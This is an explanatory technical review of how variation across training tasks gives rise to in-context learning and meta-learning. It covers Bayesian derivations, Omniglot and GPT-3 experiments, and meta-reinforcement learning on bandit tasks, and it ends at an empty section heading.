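# How variability across training environments gives rise to in-context learning and meta-learning

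## Learning in the weights and learning from the context

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to improve its predictions or actions by using information in its current input or history, without changing its weights. The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how a network turns an input into an output, and a large model has billions of them. In ordinary training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. Researchers call this in-weights learning. It usually takes many examples and its results outlast any particular input, whereas in-context learning can work from a single example but its results are lost once the input is gone.

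A language model relies on its weights when it names the capital of France, and on its context when it uses an invented word correctly after being given one definition. The second ability needs explaining because training changes only the weights, so those changes must also produce the procedure the network uses to learn from its context. Training produces such a procedure in some networks but not in others. This depends partly on the network's design, and in good part on whether the information the network needs stays the same during training or keeps changing.

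### A symbol with two possible labels

A network receives a symbol and must answer with the label A or B. Suppose first that the right answer is always A. After enough training, the network answers A regardless of the rest of the input.

Now suppose a coin toss sets the symbol's label, A or B, for each training sequence. The sequence shows the symbol once with its label, and the network has to label the symbol when it appears again later. Storing A in the weights no longer helps, because half of the sequences push the weights towards A and the other half towards B. A network that answers from its weights alone is therefore right half the time. The label appears earlier in the sequence, so a network that looks it up there can be right every time.

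The *task* is the hidden rule, reward function or environment that stays fixed for a while and may then change. Here, it is the label that the coin has given the symbol. An *episode* is one training sequence or lifetime governed by a single task. If an agent attempts the same task several times, all the attempts belong to one episode. The *task distribution* is the probability distribution from which each episode's task is drawn. Here, that is the coin.

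Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016), in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, built a larger version of the coin-toss case. Each episode used five kinds of handwritten character from Omniglot, a collection drawn from many alphabets. The researchers reshuffled the labels between episodes so that the network could not store them in its weights. Each image came with the correct label of the previous image. After 100,000 episodes, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on characters it had never seen. It labelled 36.4% correctly at a character's first appearance, 82.8% at the second and 98.1% at the tenth. The first figure is above the 20% expected from guessing among five labels because the network could rule out labels that already belonged to other characters in the episode. A plain feedforward network, which cannot carry information from one image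 to the next, stayed between 19% and 25% throughout.

So the network must store information from the current episode. Santoro and colleagues gave their network an external memory. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries internal values, called its state, from each step to the next. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with gates that control what enters and leaves its memory cells. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps a representation of every earlier position. It retrieves information from them by attention, which scores the earlier positions for relevance to the current one and takes a weighted average of their contents.

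### Two timescales

In the coin-toss case, the network learns at two speeds. The slow, outer process updates the weights across many episodes. The fast, inner process runs within one episode and changes only the activations, the temporary values that the network computes as it reads. Meta-learning is slow learning across episodes that produces a faster learning process within an episode. When both processes learn from reward, it is called meta-reinforcement learning, and the standard example is recurrent agents that learn to play unfamiliar slot machines.

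The difference from ordinary training fits in one formula. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise a loss L, the measure of error, on one dataset D. Santoro and colleagues write the aim of meta-learning as an average over datasets:

θ* = argmin_θ E_{D∼p(D)} [ L(D; θ) ]

Here p(D) is the task distribution and each D is an episode. The formula does not specify a learning algorithm, but training can produce one, because the loss adds up the errors at every step of an episode, and the only way to make few errors on an unpredictable task is to use information from the early steps in the later ones. In the label example, the outer process can store in the weights a procedure such as "find the earlier appearance of this symbol and repeat the label beside it". The inner process carries out that procedure, and the fact that the label is B in the current episode is stored only in the activations.

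According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), the inner learner may have a completely different learning rate or update rule from the outer one, and it may favour different kinds of solution. The review also notes that a problem can be new to the inner learner, which has to work it out from the examples at hand, even when the outer learner has trained on thousands like it. This distinction matters for every claim about new tasks.

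### Telling the two apart

When a symbol's label is chosen at random for each sequence, a network that predicts it better than chance must be using the context. With most training data, accurate predictions don't prove this. Suppose a symbol's label is always A, and every sequence also shows the symbol with an A beside it. A network that has stored the label in its weights and a network that reads it from the context will both predict A, so they have the same training error. To find out which strategy a network uses, the experimenter has to build prompts on which the two strategies give different answers.

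Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used two such prompts to test transformers trained on Omniglot characters with permanent labels. To test in-context learning, they took two characters that never occurred in training, randomly labeled one 0 and the other 1, and showed the model four examples of each before it had to label one more. The labels were random, so the weights could not supply the answer. The researchers compared only the model's scores for 0 and 1, so chance was one half, and a model that merely repeated a label from the prompt would do no better than that. To test in-weights learning, they had the model label a familiar character that was absent from the context. Only the weights could supply this label, and since it could be any label from training, chance was usually 1 in 1,600.

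Both tests measure what a model can do when one source is missing. A third kind of prompt supplies both sources but makes them conflict. In the running example, the network has learned that the symbol's label is A, and the prompt shows it with a B. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, swapped the labels of two familiar characters in this way. A score of 1 means that the output always follows the context, and a score of 0 means that it always follows the stored label. Neither answer is a mistake, since the training data never established which source should take priority. The score therefore measures a preference, which the experimenters could track during training.

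These tests can mislead when a model combines what it stored in its weights with what is in the context. Singh and colleagues added a prompt in which the query's character is missing from the context but its correct label is present, attached to some other character. By the end of training, their network picked the correct label 98.7% of the time, against a chance level of 50%. On the usual in-weights test, where the label is missing too, it barely rose above chance. The network had stored the pairings but could use them only to choose among labels in the context, so the usual test alone would have made it look as if it had stored almost nothing.

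Copying is another problem, because a model can repeat a label from the prompt without having matched it to anything. *Contrast Matters* (2026), a study of models that train with examples in their context, therefore tracks copying with a separate diagnostic, alongside its probes for the two kinds of learning. Language models also pose a further difficulty, because every word carries associations from training. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) therefore replaces the vectors that represent chosen words with random ones. If the model still completes the task, it must be working from the arrangement of the context, since the words no longer carry any meaning from training.

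Success from context also doesn't show whether the ability extends to new tasks. A network may store its training tasks and use the examples only to recognise which one is present (a specialised solution), or it may estimate whatever task the examples imply (a general solution). Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, distinguishes the two by subtracting the error on training tasks from the error on new tasks, using new data in both cases. A difference of zero means the model does no better on tasks it was trained on.

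### From learning to learn to few-shot prompting

The idea of training a system to learn is much older than transformers. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, dates his work on it to his 1987 diploma thesis. There he applied genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by variation and selection, to itself, so that the system would evolve better ways of evolving programs, with further levels above that. In the early 1990s he designed recurrent networks that could read and rewrite their own connection weights during an episode. Schmidhuber reserves "true metalearning" for systems whose learning algorithm can modify itself in an open-ended way, while most later authors use the word more loosely for any slow learning process that produces a fast one.

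*Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, 2001) presented the version closest to present-day in-context learning, in which the weights stayed fixed during an episode. Each training sequence used a single mathematical function, and the function changed between sequences. At every step, the network received a new input together with the correct result for the previous one. After training on 128 quadratic functions of two variables, an LSTM with 5,373 weights could approximate a new one from about 35 examples. Its mean squared error per step was 0.00068 on test sequences and 0.00061 on training sequences, so it was not just recognising functions it had stored. The other recurrent designs tested in the paper failed even on a simpler set of logical functions, which is early evidence that varied tasks do not help a network that cannot retain information from earlier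 in an episode.

A companion paper, *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001), attributes the difference between regular learning and meta-learning to the training data. Both can use the same network and training algorithm, but in regular learning the examples come from one function, and in meta-learning they come from many. In the trained networks, the memory cells represented each task in a form that matched the task distribution. For the sixteen logical functions of two inputs, the cells held a four-digit binary code, enough to number all sixteen. For a continuous family of functions with three parameters, they held three continuous values.

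Episode length also affected how quickly and accurately the network learned. On that three-parameter family, Hochreiter and colleagues found that a network trained on 64 examples per function needed about 10 examples to learn a new function, while one trained on 1,000 per function needed about 50 but was more accurate in the end. In a long episode the first few errors make up a small share of the total loss, so training rewards fast learning less.

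In all these experiments, researchers designed the episodes deliberately. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, to predict the next piece of text, without designing any episodes. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave it a written instruction or some demonstrations of a task, typically between 10 and 100, and had it continue the text with no weight updates. Supplying several demonstrations in this way is called few-shot prompting. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Smaller models in the same family tended to gain less from demonstrations. Brown and colleagues called the inner loop of meta-learning "in-context learning" and suggested that ordinary text might supply the outer loop, since a single passage sometimes repeats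 the same small task several times.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" leaves open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognises one that it saw in training. Its TriviaQA scores cannot settle the question, because the weights must already hold the answers and the demonstrations may do little more than show what sort of reply is wanted. Randomly assigned labels make a much clearer test, because the model cannot have learned them in training. This is one reason why so much later research has gone back to small models and artificial data.

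The small models also let researchers vary the data one property at a time. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple account of which kind of learning to expect. Suppose a model has two predictors, one that uses only the query and one that uses only the labels in the context, and for each input follows whichever is likely to be more accurate. Items that recur often enough for the weights to learn them then favour in-weights learning, while a large number of rare items, each predictable from its context, favours in-context learning.

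That account covers only variation in how often items appear. Training environments can also differ in how often the task changes between episodes and how clearly each episode reveals its task. The number of training tasks, how widely they are spread, and the amount of training may also matter. Which of these factors determine whether a model keeps adapting after its weights stop changing?

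## Why hidden variation between tasks rewards inference from context

Training lowers a loss, so we can approach that question by asking which predictor has the lowest loss when the task varies. In the earlier example of the symbol with two labels, the context contained the answer, but more often it gives only partial evidence. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. In each episode, someone draws a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. Before each toss, a network has to estimate the probability of heads from the earlier tosses, without ever being told which coin was drawn.

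Out of 1,000 episodes, about 500 use each coin. The first toss is heads in about 450 episodes with the first coin and 50 with the second, so about 500 episodes begin with a head. In those 500, the second toss is heads about 405 times with the first coin and 5 times with the second, or 82% of the time, so the best prediction after one head is an 82% chance of another. A network can learn to make this prediction by matching the frequencies in its training data, without a label for the coin or a built-in theory of probability. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the training samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.

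### The predictor with the lowest expected loss

The general argument uses log loss, the usual loss for language models and other sequence predictors. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so a confident wrong prediction costs a great deal. Write τ for the hidden task, c for the context, x for the next outcome and q(x | c) for the model's prediction. P(τ), the probability of each task before any evidence, is called the prior. The expected loss is

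E[loss] = Σ_τ P(τ) Σ_{c,x} P(c, x | τ) [ −log q(x | c) ]

The prediction depends only on the context, so the sum over tasks collapses into P(c, x), the overall frequency with which a context and an outcome occur together. The loss then splits into two parts:

E[loss] = H(X | C) + Σ_c P(c) KL( P(· | c) ‖ q(· | c) )

The first part, an entropy, is the average uncertainty about the next outcome that remains once the context is known. No model can reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when q(x | c) equals P(x | c) for every context that occurs in training. In terms of tasks, this best prediction is

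P(x | c) = Σ_τ P(τ | c) P(x | τ, c), with P(τ | c) ∝ P(τ) P(c | τ)

and its name is the posterior predictive distribution. It averages the predictions that would be right for each task, and gives each task a weight that combines how common it is with how well it fits the context. As the context grows, the weights on the tasks change and the formula stays the same. A network that computes it therefore learns in context.

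Not knowing the task adds only a limited amount to a predictor's total loss. The averaged distribution gives any sequence at least P(τ) times the probability that the true task τ gives it, so its total loss over an episode exceeds that of a predictor that knows the task by at most log 1/P(τ). With two equally likely coins, this limit is 1 bit (the uncertainty in one fair coin toss), however long the episode lasts. With 1,024 equally likely coins, it is 10 bits.

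### How much the context can be worth

A model that ignores the context can do no better than to predict the overall frequencies P(x), at an expected loss of H(X). The best model that uses the context has an expected loss of H(X | C). The difference is the mutual information between the context and the next outcome:

I(C; X) = H(X) − H(X | C)

This is the most any model can gain from using the context, compared with the best model that ignores it. A model whose predictions differ from the posterior predictive distribution gains less, and may do worse than if it had ignored the context.

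In the coin example, one toss has no direct influence on the next. The context bears on the next outcome only through what it reveals about the task, which gives two further limits:

I(C; X) ≤ I(C; τ) and I(C; X) ≤ I(τ; X)

If every episode has the same task, there is nothing to infer, and both limits are zero. The first limit is also zero if the task varies but the context contains no evidence of it, and the second is also zero if the task does not affect the next outcome. Hidden variation therefore rewards inference only if early outcomes carry evidence of the task and later outcomes depend on it.

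These limits hold only when outcomes are independent once the task is fixed. In language they are not, because each word constrains the next even when the subject stays the same. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, give the example of a random binary sequence that never has two 1s in a row. The rule never varies, yet the last symbol helps to predict the next one, and earlier symbols add nothing further. A hidden task, by contrast, stays fixed throughout the episode, so even its first outcomes can improve predictions much later. Riechers and colleagues define in-context learning as any fall in loss over the context, so their term covers both cases.

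The variation can also arise within a single endless stream of data, without anyone designing separate episodes. Ortega and colleagues point out that a predictor with finitely many memory states must return to some state again and again as it reads such a stream. Each return works like the start of a new episode, and the condition of the data source at that moment serves as the hidden task.

### Three coins

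Three versions of the coin game show how the gain depends on the task distribution. In each, the network is given the result of the first toss, a head, and has to predict the second.

| Coin used in an episode | Probability of heads before any toss | After one head | Average gain from one toss | Average gain after very many tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same coin, with bias 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
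| Bias 0.9 or 0.1, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.32 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Any bias from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0.08 bits | 0.28 bits |

With a single coin, the prediction stays at 0.7 whatever the context holds. Each toss is still hard to predict, with an entropy of 0.88 bits, but the tosses are independent, so earlier ones cannot reduce this uncertainty. Noise in the outcomes therefore does not reward inference from context the way variation between tasks does.

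With two coins, a head raises the probability of the 0.9 coin from 0.5 to 0.9. The predicted probability that the next toss is also a head becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which reduces the uncertainty about that toss from 1 bit to 0.68 bits. A tail would lower the prediction to 0.18, which also leaves 0.68 bits, so the average gain from seeing the first toss is 0.32 bits.

In the third version, a head makes high biases more likely in proportion to their size, and the average bias becomes 2/3. More generally, after h heads in n tosses, the best prediction is (h + 1)/(n + 2). A prediction of 2/3 leaves about 0.92 bits of uncertainty, so one toss reduces uncertainty by only 0.08 bits. The reduction is small partly because many of the possible coins are close to fair, and even knowing the exact bias of such a coin helps little. One toss also does little to distinguish a bias of 0.6 from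 one of 0.7. It yields less than a third of the long-run gain, compared with about 60% in the two-coin game. Ten tosses yield about 0.22 bits, or four fifths of the long-run gain.

The number of possible tasks affects how quickly the context becomes useful. Riechers and colleagues calculate that with only a few possible coins, the excess uncertainty eventually shrinks exponentially with the number of tosses. With a continuous range of biases, it shrinks roughly as 1/n after n tosses, so doubling the tosses roughly halves it.

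These gains are averages over the task distribution, and predictions on an individual task can get worse. Suppose the coin in the third version is fair. Before any toss, the prediction of 0.5 is correct. After one toss, the prediction moves to 2/3 or 1/3, and the expected loss rises from 1 bit to about 1.08. The loss falls again only as more tosses bring the prediction back toward 0.5. Transformers that Riechers and colleagues trained on sets of evenly spaced biases showed this temporary rise when given a fair coin. How well a model does on one task in context therefore depends on the other tasks it was trained on.

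### Tests on trained networks

Coins are also a good test because the best prediction is known exactly. To predict the next toss of a coin of unknown bias, a predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far. A head followed by a tail should therefore leave it in the same state as a tail followed by a head. Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states along their two main directions of variation. The states formed a lattice very similar to the grid of possible counts, although the network was never given the counts during training.

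Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained networks with optimal strategies more systematically. They trained LSTMs ten times on each of ten prediction tasks and four tasks with two slot machines. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and they could compute the optimal strategy for every task. Given the same observations, the networks made predictions almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones, and on the slot machines they earned almost the same reward as the optimal player.

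Similar outputs can come from different computations, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states. They fitted a mapping from the network's states to those of the optimal predictor and found that the mapped states produced the right outputs. The reverse mapping was less reliable, probably because the networks stored more than they needed. For example, the sequences head-tail-head and tail-head-head require the same prediction, but a network may represent them differently. The match in outputs is stronger evidence than the match in states. On the slot-machine tasks, even untrained networks scored well on the state comparison, perhaps because a large random network gives almost every history a distinct state.

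Mikulik and colleagues' tasks stayed fixed within each episode. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) used binary sequences in which the coin's bias changed abruptly and without any signal. They count the whole schedule of changes and biases as the hidden task, so the derivation still holds. However, the best predictor is much harder to compute, because it has to weigh every plausible set of switching points. For example, a run of tails after many heads could be chance, or the bias could have changed so that the old evidence no longer applies.

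For two ways of generating the switches, known algorithms compute the optimal prediction exactly. Genewein and colleagues compared these algorithms with plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, versions of both with an added memory stack, and transformers, training each design from ten random starting points on sequences of 256 symbols. On one of the two distributions, every run of every design matched the optimal algorithm almost exactly. On the other, the best run of each design came close, though the plain recurrent network had a somewhat larger error. When the switches came at regular intervals, the networks learned the timing and did as well as a predictor that is given the switching points.

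The networks had learned solutions fitted to their training distribution. When Genewein and colleagues tested them on sequences with a different pattern of switches, networks trained on one distribution performed much like the optimal algorithm for that distribution, whose assumptions no longer held. Networks trained on the other distribution were slightly more robust than the optimal algorithm for it. Errors also grew on sequences longer than those in training. This dependence on the training distribution fits the Bayesian account, in which training supplies both the prior and the method of updating it.

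Riechers and colleagues tested the account on a wider range of sources. They calculated in advance how the loss should fall across positions in the context, and transformers approached the predicted curves during training. In a toy version of text, "Mr." was followed by "Dursley" in half of the sequences and by "Wonka" in the other half. Once either name had appeared, a trained transformer predicted it with high confidence after the next "Mr." A recurrent network reached nearly the same loss as the transformers at every position, although it must use a different mechanism.

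### From coins to documents

In ordinary text, hidden properties such as subject and format persist through a document and can act as unlabelled tasks. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) treats such a property as a hidden concept. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that infers from the first sentences that the text is biographical can better predict the later ones. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", the same inference leads the model to predict "Polish".

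The difficulty is that no biography reads like this prompt. It jumps from a nationality straight to another person's name, which is improbable under any concept in the training data, so the derivation above does not apply directly. Xie and colleagues prove that inference can still succeed if the prompt's concept τ* is distinct enough from every alternative τ:

Σ_j KL_j(τ* ‖ τ) > ε_start + ε_delim

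The left side adds up the evidence for the true concept over the words or other tokens of one example. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the unnatural start of each example and the separator between examples. If the inequality holds, each further example adds net evidence for the true concept, and the predictions approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows. When concepts are too similar for the inequality to hold, longer examples still reduce the error, because the inputs as well as the answers carry information about the concept.

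The proof assumes that the model has fitted its training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept appeared in training. It therefore explains how a model could identify a familiar task from demonstrations, but not how it could learn an unfamiliar one. Xie and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset with hidden concepts, on which both transformers and LSTMs learned in context. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and further experiments showed that the hidden concepts were crucial to this ability. These results show that persistent hidden structure can be enough for next-word prediction to produce in-context learning, but not that it is the main cause in a model trained on real text.

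### From the best predictor to a trained network

The derivation identifies the best predictor for a given distribution, but it does not show that a particular network, trained for a finite time, will find it. Genewein and colleagues note that this requires that some setting of the network's weights can produce the optimal predictions and that training reaches that setting. The theory of Ortega and colleagues assumes that training finds the minimum, which they call a very strong assumption.

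The first condition requires memory. Genewein and colleagues prove that a predictor without memory, however large, cannot in general approach the posterior predictive distribution, and the same argument applies to one that receives only a fixed number of recent outcomes. In Mikulik and colleagues' experiments, feedforward networks given only a short window of the past did far worse than LSTMs. On some tasks, networks with a window as long as the episode did almost as well as the LSTMs, but on others the improvement levelled off before that.

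Details of the input matter too. The transformers that Riechers and colleagues trained on coin sequences could not fit the first few positions even approximately until a special marker was placed before each sequence. A low training loss also does not guarantee that a model will use a prompt well. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, larger models learned better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss. Their theory cannot explain this difference because it considers only the training distribution.

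Some evidence also counts against a strictly Bayesian reading of large language models. When the order of the observations is irrelevant, a Bayesian predictor's forecasts must satisfy the martingale property, meaning the average of its possible next forecasts equals its present one. In the two-coin game, the forecast moves from 0.5 to either 0.82 or 0.18 with equal probability, so the average is still 0.5. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on obtaining expert judgements from language models, cites research in which such models violated this property. A model that violates it can still benefit considerably from its context.

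The argument is weakest where the test tasks differ from the training tasks. Contexts that never occur in training contribute nothing to the expected loss, so a network could achieve the lowest possible loss and still respond to them in any way. Even when a context could have occurred in training, the response that is optimal for the training tasks may be poor for the test task. A network that computed the best prediction for the two-coin game would never settle on 50% for a fair coin, because its prior contains only 0.9 and 0.1. Its forecasts would drift towards one or the other, and its loss would approach 1.74 bits per toss, whereas always predicting 50% would give a loss of 1 bit.

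For a finite set of training tasks, the posterior predictive distribution averages over those tasks alone, so it is specialised to them, but training can produce a different solution. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) reports that transformers trained on enough different tasks depart from the optimal predictor for those tasks and solve new ones. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) show in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* that limited data can also favour a general solution for a time.

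## How reinforcement learning across tasks produces a second learning process

A predictor sees the next coin toss whatever it predicts, but an agent choosing among slot machines learns only about the machines it plays, so it has to decide what to find out. A pull that yields information may pay less than a pull on the best machine so far. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) introduced nearly the same method for training a network to handle this tradeoff. Both used an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to train a recurrent network across many tasks. The trained network could then learn a new task from reward with its weights frozen.

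### The training procedure

Training repeats four steps.

1. The training program draws a task from the task distribution and resets the recurrent network's internal state, usually called the hidden state.
2. At each step, the network receives the current observation, its own previous action and the reward that followed. It outputs a probability for each possible next action.
3. The hidden state persists for as long as the task stays the same. If the agent gets several attempts at one maze, the state carries over from each attempt to the next, and Duan and colleagues add an input that marks where an attempt ends.
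4. The reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The program then draws a new task.

Wang and colleagues used an LSTM, with only 48 units in the slot machine experiments, and trained it with advantage actor-critic. The network estimates how much reward is still to come, and the algorithm makes an action more likely if the reward that follows exceeds that estimate. Duan and colleagues used a different recurrent design and training algorithm, so the method does not depend on either choice.

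In this procedure, the outer algorithm uses reward to change the weights, and the network also receives reward as an input. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input but left the outer algorithm unchanged, the agents performed at chance on all their slot-machine tasks.

### Why exploration pays

As before, τ is the task. Write r_t for the reward at step t and γ for a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards slightly less weight. The outer algorithm looks for weights θ that maximise

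J(θ) = E_{τ∼p(τ)} [ Σ_{t=1}^{T} γ^t r_t ]

The sum runs to the end of the whole episode, across every attempt at the task. An early action therefore gets credit for rewards that arrive much later, including those the agent could earn only because of what the action revealed.

Wang and colleagues tested this with an eleven-armed bandit, a slot-machine problem in which each choice is called an arm. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1, and the position of the good arm changed between episodes. The eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and its reward indicated which arm was good, so 0.2 meant arm 2. An episode lasted five pulls. On the first pull, the informative arm gives 0.55 on average and each of the others gives 1.4, so an agent that maximised its immediate reward would never pull it. Over the whole episode, though, pulling the informative arm first and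 then the good arm earns 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average, while trying the other arms one by one until it finds the good one earns an agent 11. The trained network pulled the informative arm once and then the good arm for the rest of the episode.

This strategy is hard to learn because the information doesn't help until the network can use it, and the network can't learn to use it without sometimes obtaining it. Wang and colleagues encouraged random choices early in training and gradually withdrew the encouragement. They also made the information easy to read by giving the network a separate input for each possible reward. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, instead supplied the reward as a single number. Their standard agent still learned to pull the informative arm first, but it did not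 consistently use the information it gained. A second agent, whose recurrent part they trained to predict upcoming observations and rewards, learned the optimal strategy. This suggests that training on reward alone may not teach the network to retain what it discovers, even when the objective makes exploration worthwhile.

The amount of exploration also depends on which rewards the objective includes. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant that leaves out the rewards from the first few attempts. The agent can take more risks during those attempts because only its later rewards count.

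### What the hidden state must carry

A simpler bandit has two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and a coin toss decides which is which in each episode. An agent that always pulls the same arm is rewarded on half of its pulls on average.

An agent with memory can do much better. Suppose it starts with arm 1 and wins. As in the two-coin game, a second pull on it then wins with probability 0.82. If the first pull loses, the agent should switch to arm 2, which wins with the same probability. A win on arm 1 and a loss on arm 2 are equally good evidence for arm 1, and each multiplies the odds in its favour by nine. All the evidence therefore fits into one number:

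d = (wins on arm 1 + losses on arm 2) − (losses on arm 1 + wins on arm 2)

The probability that arm 1 is better is 9^d / (1 + 9^d), so the agent should pull arm 1 when d is positive and arm 2 when it is negative. An agent that follows this rule wins about 89 times in 100 pulls on average. The weights can store the rule, but the hidden state has to hold the value of d.

Now suppose each arm has its own win probability, drawn independently from the range 0 to 1. A win on one arm then gives the agent no information about the other, so one number is no longer enough. As Mikulik and colleagues note, the optimal player needs four numbers, the successes and failures on each arm. It also needs to know how many pulls remain. If arm 1 has won six of its ten pulls, its estimated win probability is 7/12, or about 0.58, while an untried arm 2 has an estimate of 0.5. Early in the episode, arm 2 is still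 worth trying because it might turn out to be much better. On the last pull, arm 1 is the better choice because the agent will have no chance to use what it learns about arm 2. Wang and colleagues gave their network the number of the current pull as an input.

Beck and colleagues describe the same requirement in general terms, saying that the best policy must depend on the whole history or on an equally useful summary of it, such as the posterior distribution over tasks.

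### Comparison with standard bandit algorithms

Researchers have studied bandits for decades, so there are strong existing algorithms to compare with the learned procedure. Thompson sampling draws a plausible win probability for each arm from the posterior and plays the arm with the highest draw. Upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a bonus to the estimate of any arm it has tried only a few times. The Gittins index scores each arm by the long-run value of playing it, including the value of what further pulls could reveal.

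Wang and colleagues trained their network on 20,000 two-armed bandits with independent win probabilities and 100 pulls each. On new bandits, it lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB but more than the Gittins index. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training settings. The researchers picked those five on one set of test episodes and measured their performance on another. The results therefore reflect tuning, and an untuned run could do much worse.

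Duan and colleagues tested nine combinations of numbers of arms and pulls. These are the results for three of them, each averaged over 1,000 new bandits.

| Total reward | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

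On a short game, a network trained for exactly that length can have a small advantage over the Gittins index. Wang and colleagues call the index optimal for a fixed number of pulls, but Binz and Endres (2019) point out in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?* that it is optimal only when the game never ends and the value of future rewards shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Duan and colleagues also had to use approximations of the index.

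RL² performed much worse than the Gittins index on the largest bandit problem. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network architecture to imitate the index's choices, and it then performed as well as the index. This showed that the network could represent a better strategy than the one it had learned through reinforcement learning.

### Fitting the regularities of the training tasks

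The learned procedure differs from a general-purpose algorithm most clearly when the tasks share structure. Wang and colleagues trained agents on two-armed bandits whose win probabilities always added to 1, so each pull gave information about both arms. Standard algorithms treat the arms as unrelated and use the result only to update their estimate for the arm pulled. On these bandits, agents trained on linked arms performed about as well as the Gittins index and better than agents trained on independent arms.

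When the arms were independent, the advantage reversed, and every agent trained on linked arms did worse than an agent trained on independent ones. The one-number rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the arms win with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, and the agent starts on the second. It wins most of its pulls, counts each win as evidence against the first arm, and may never discover that the first arm is better. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, the agent keeps losing and switching arms, and in the long run it spends a third of its pulls on the worse one.

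Changing the arms' probabilities did less harm than breaking the link between them. Agents trained on arms with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, or 0.25 and 0.75, also did well when the probability could take any value, provided that the arms remained linked. On the hardest pair, 0.4 and 0.6, they matched or slightly beat agents trained on that pair. Training on the hardest pair transferred poorly to the easier ones, perhaps because the agents never learned the original problem well.

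The agent can also learn how quickly to revise its estimates. In another experiment, the win probabilities changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, and the agent could tell which type it was in only from the rewards. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning rule to the agent's choices and found that the best-fitting learning rate was higher in the fast-changing episodes. The agent also lost less reward than the same rule did with the best single learning rate. The agent's weights were frozen, so the training algorithm's learning rate could not explain the difference.

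In a task adapted from Harry Harlow's experiments with monkeys, the agent had to learn a more abstract rule. It saw two unfamiliar images, which swapped sides at random, and the same one earned a reward throughout the episode. When tested on images that had never appeared in training, successful agents guessed on the first trial and chose correctly from the second onward, so their weights could only have stored the rule that one of the two images is always rewarded. Even with the best settings, only 43% of training runs reached this level with the stronger of two network designs, and 26% with the other.

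### The two-step task

The outer and inner learning processes seemed to differ most in a task from neuroscience. The agent first chooses between two actions, each of which leads to one of two places. The first action leads to place A with probability 0.75 and to place B otherwise, and the second action does the reverse. One place gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other does so with probability 0.1. The place with the higher chance of reward changes from episode to episode, but each action's probabilities of leading to A and B never change.

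Neuroscientists use this task to distinguish model-free learning, which repeats whatever action came before a reward, from model-based learning, which uses knowledge of where actions lead. If the second action leads to place A, which it rarely does, and the learner is rewarded there, a model-free learner tends to repeat the second action. A model-based learner switches to the first action because it leads to A more often. The trained network showed the model-based pattern, although Wang and colleagues had trained it with a model-free algorithm.

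The pattern does not prove that the network plans ahead. The routes were the same in every episode, so the hidden state only had to track which place was good, and the weights could store which action to take in each case. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a model-free system with a suitable representation can produce the same choices, and they suspect that their network works this way. The experiment still shows that the inner process can respond to reward differently from the algorithm that trained it.

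### Larger environments

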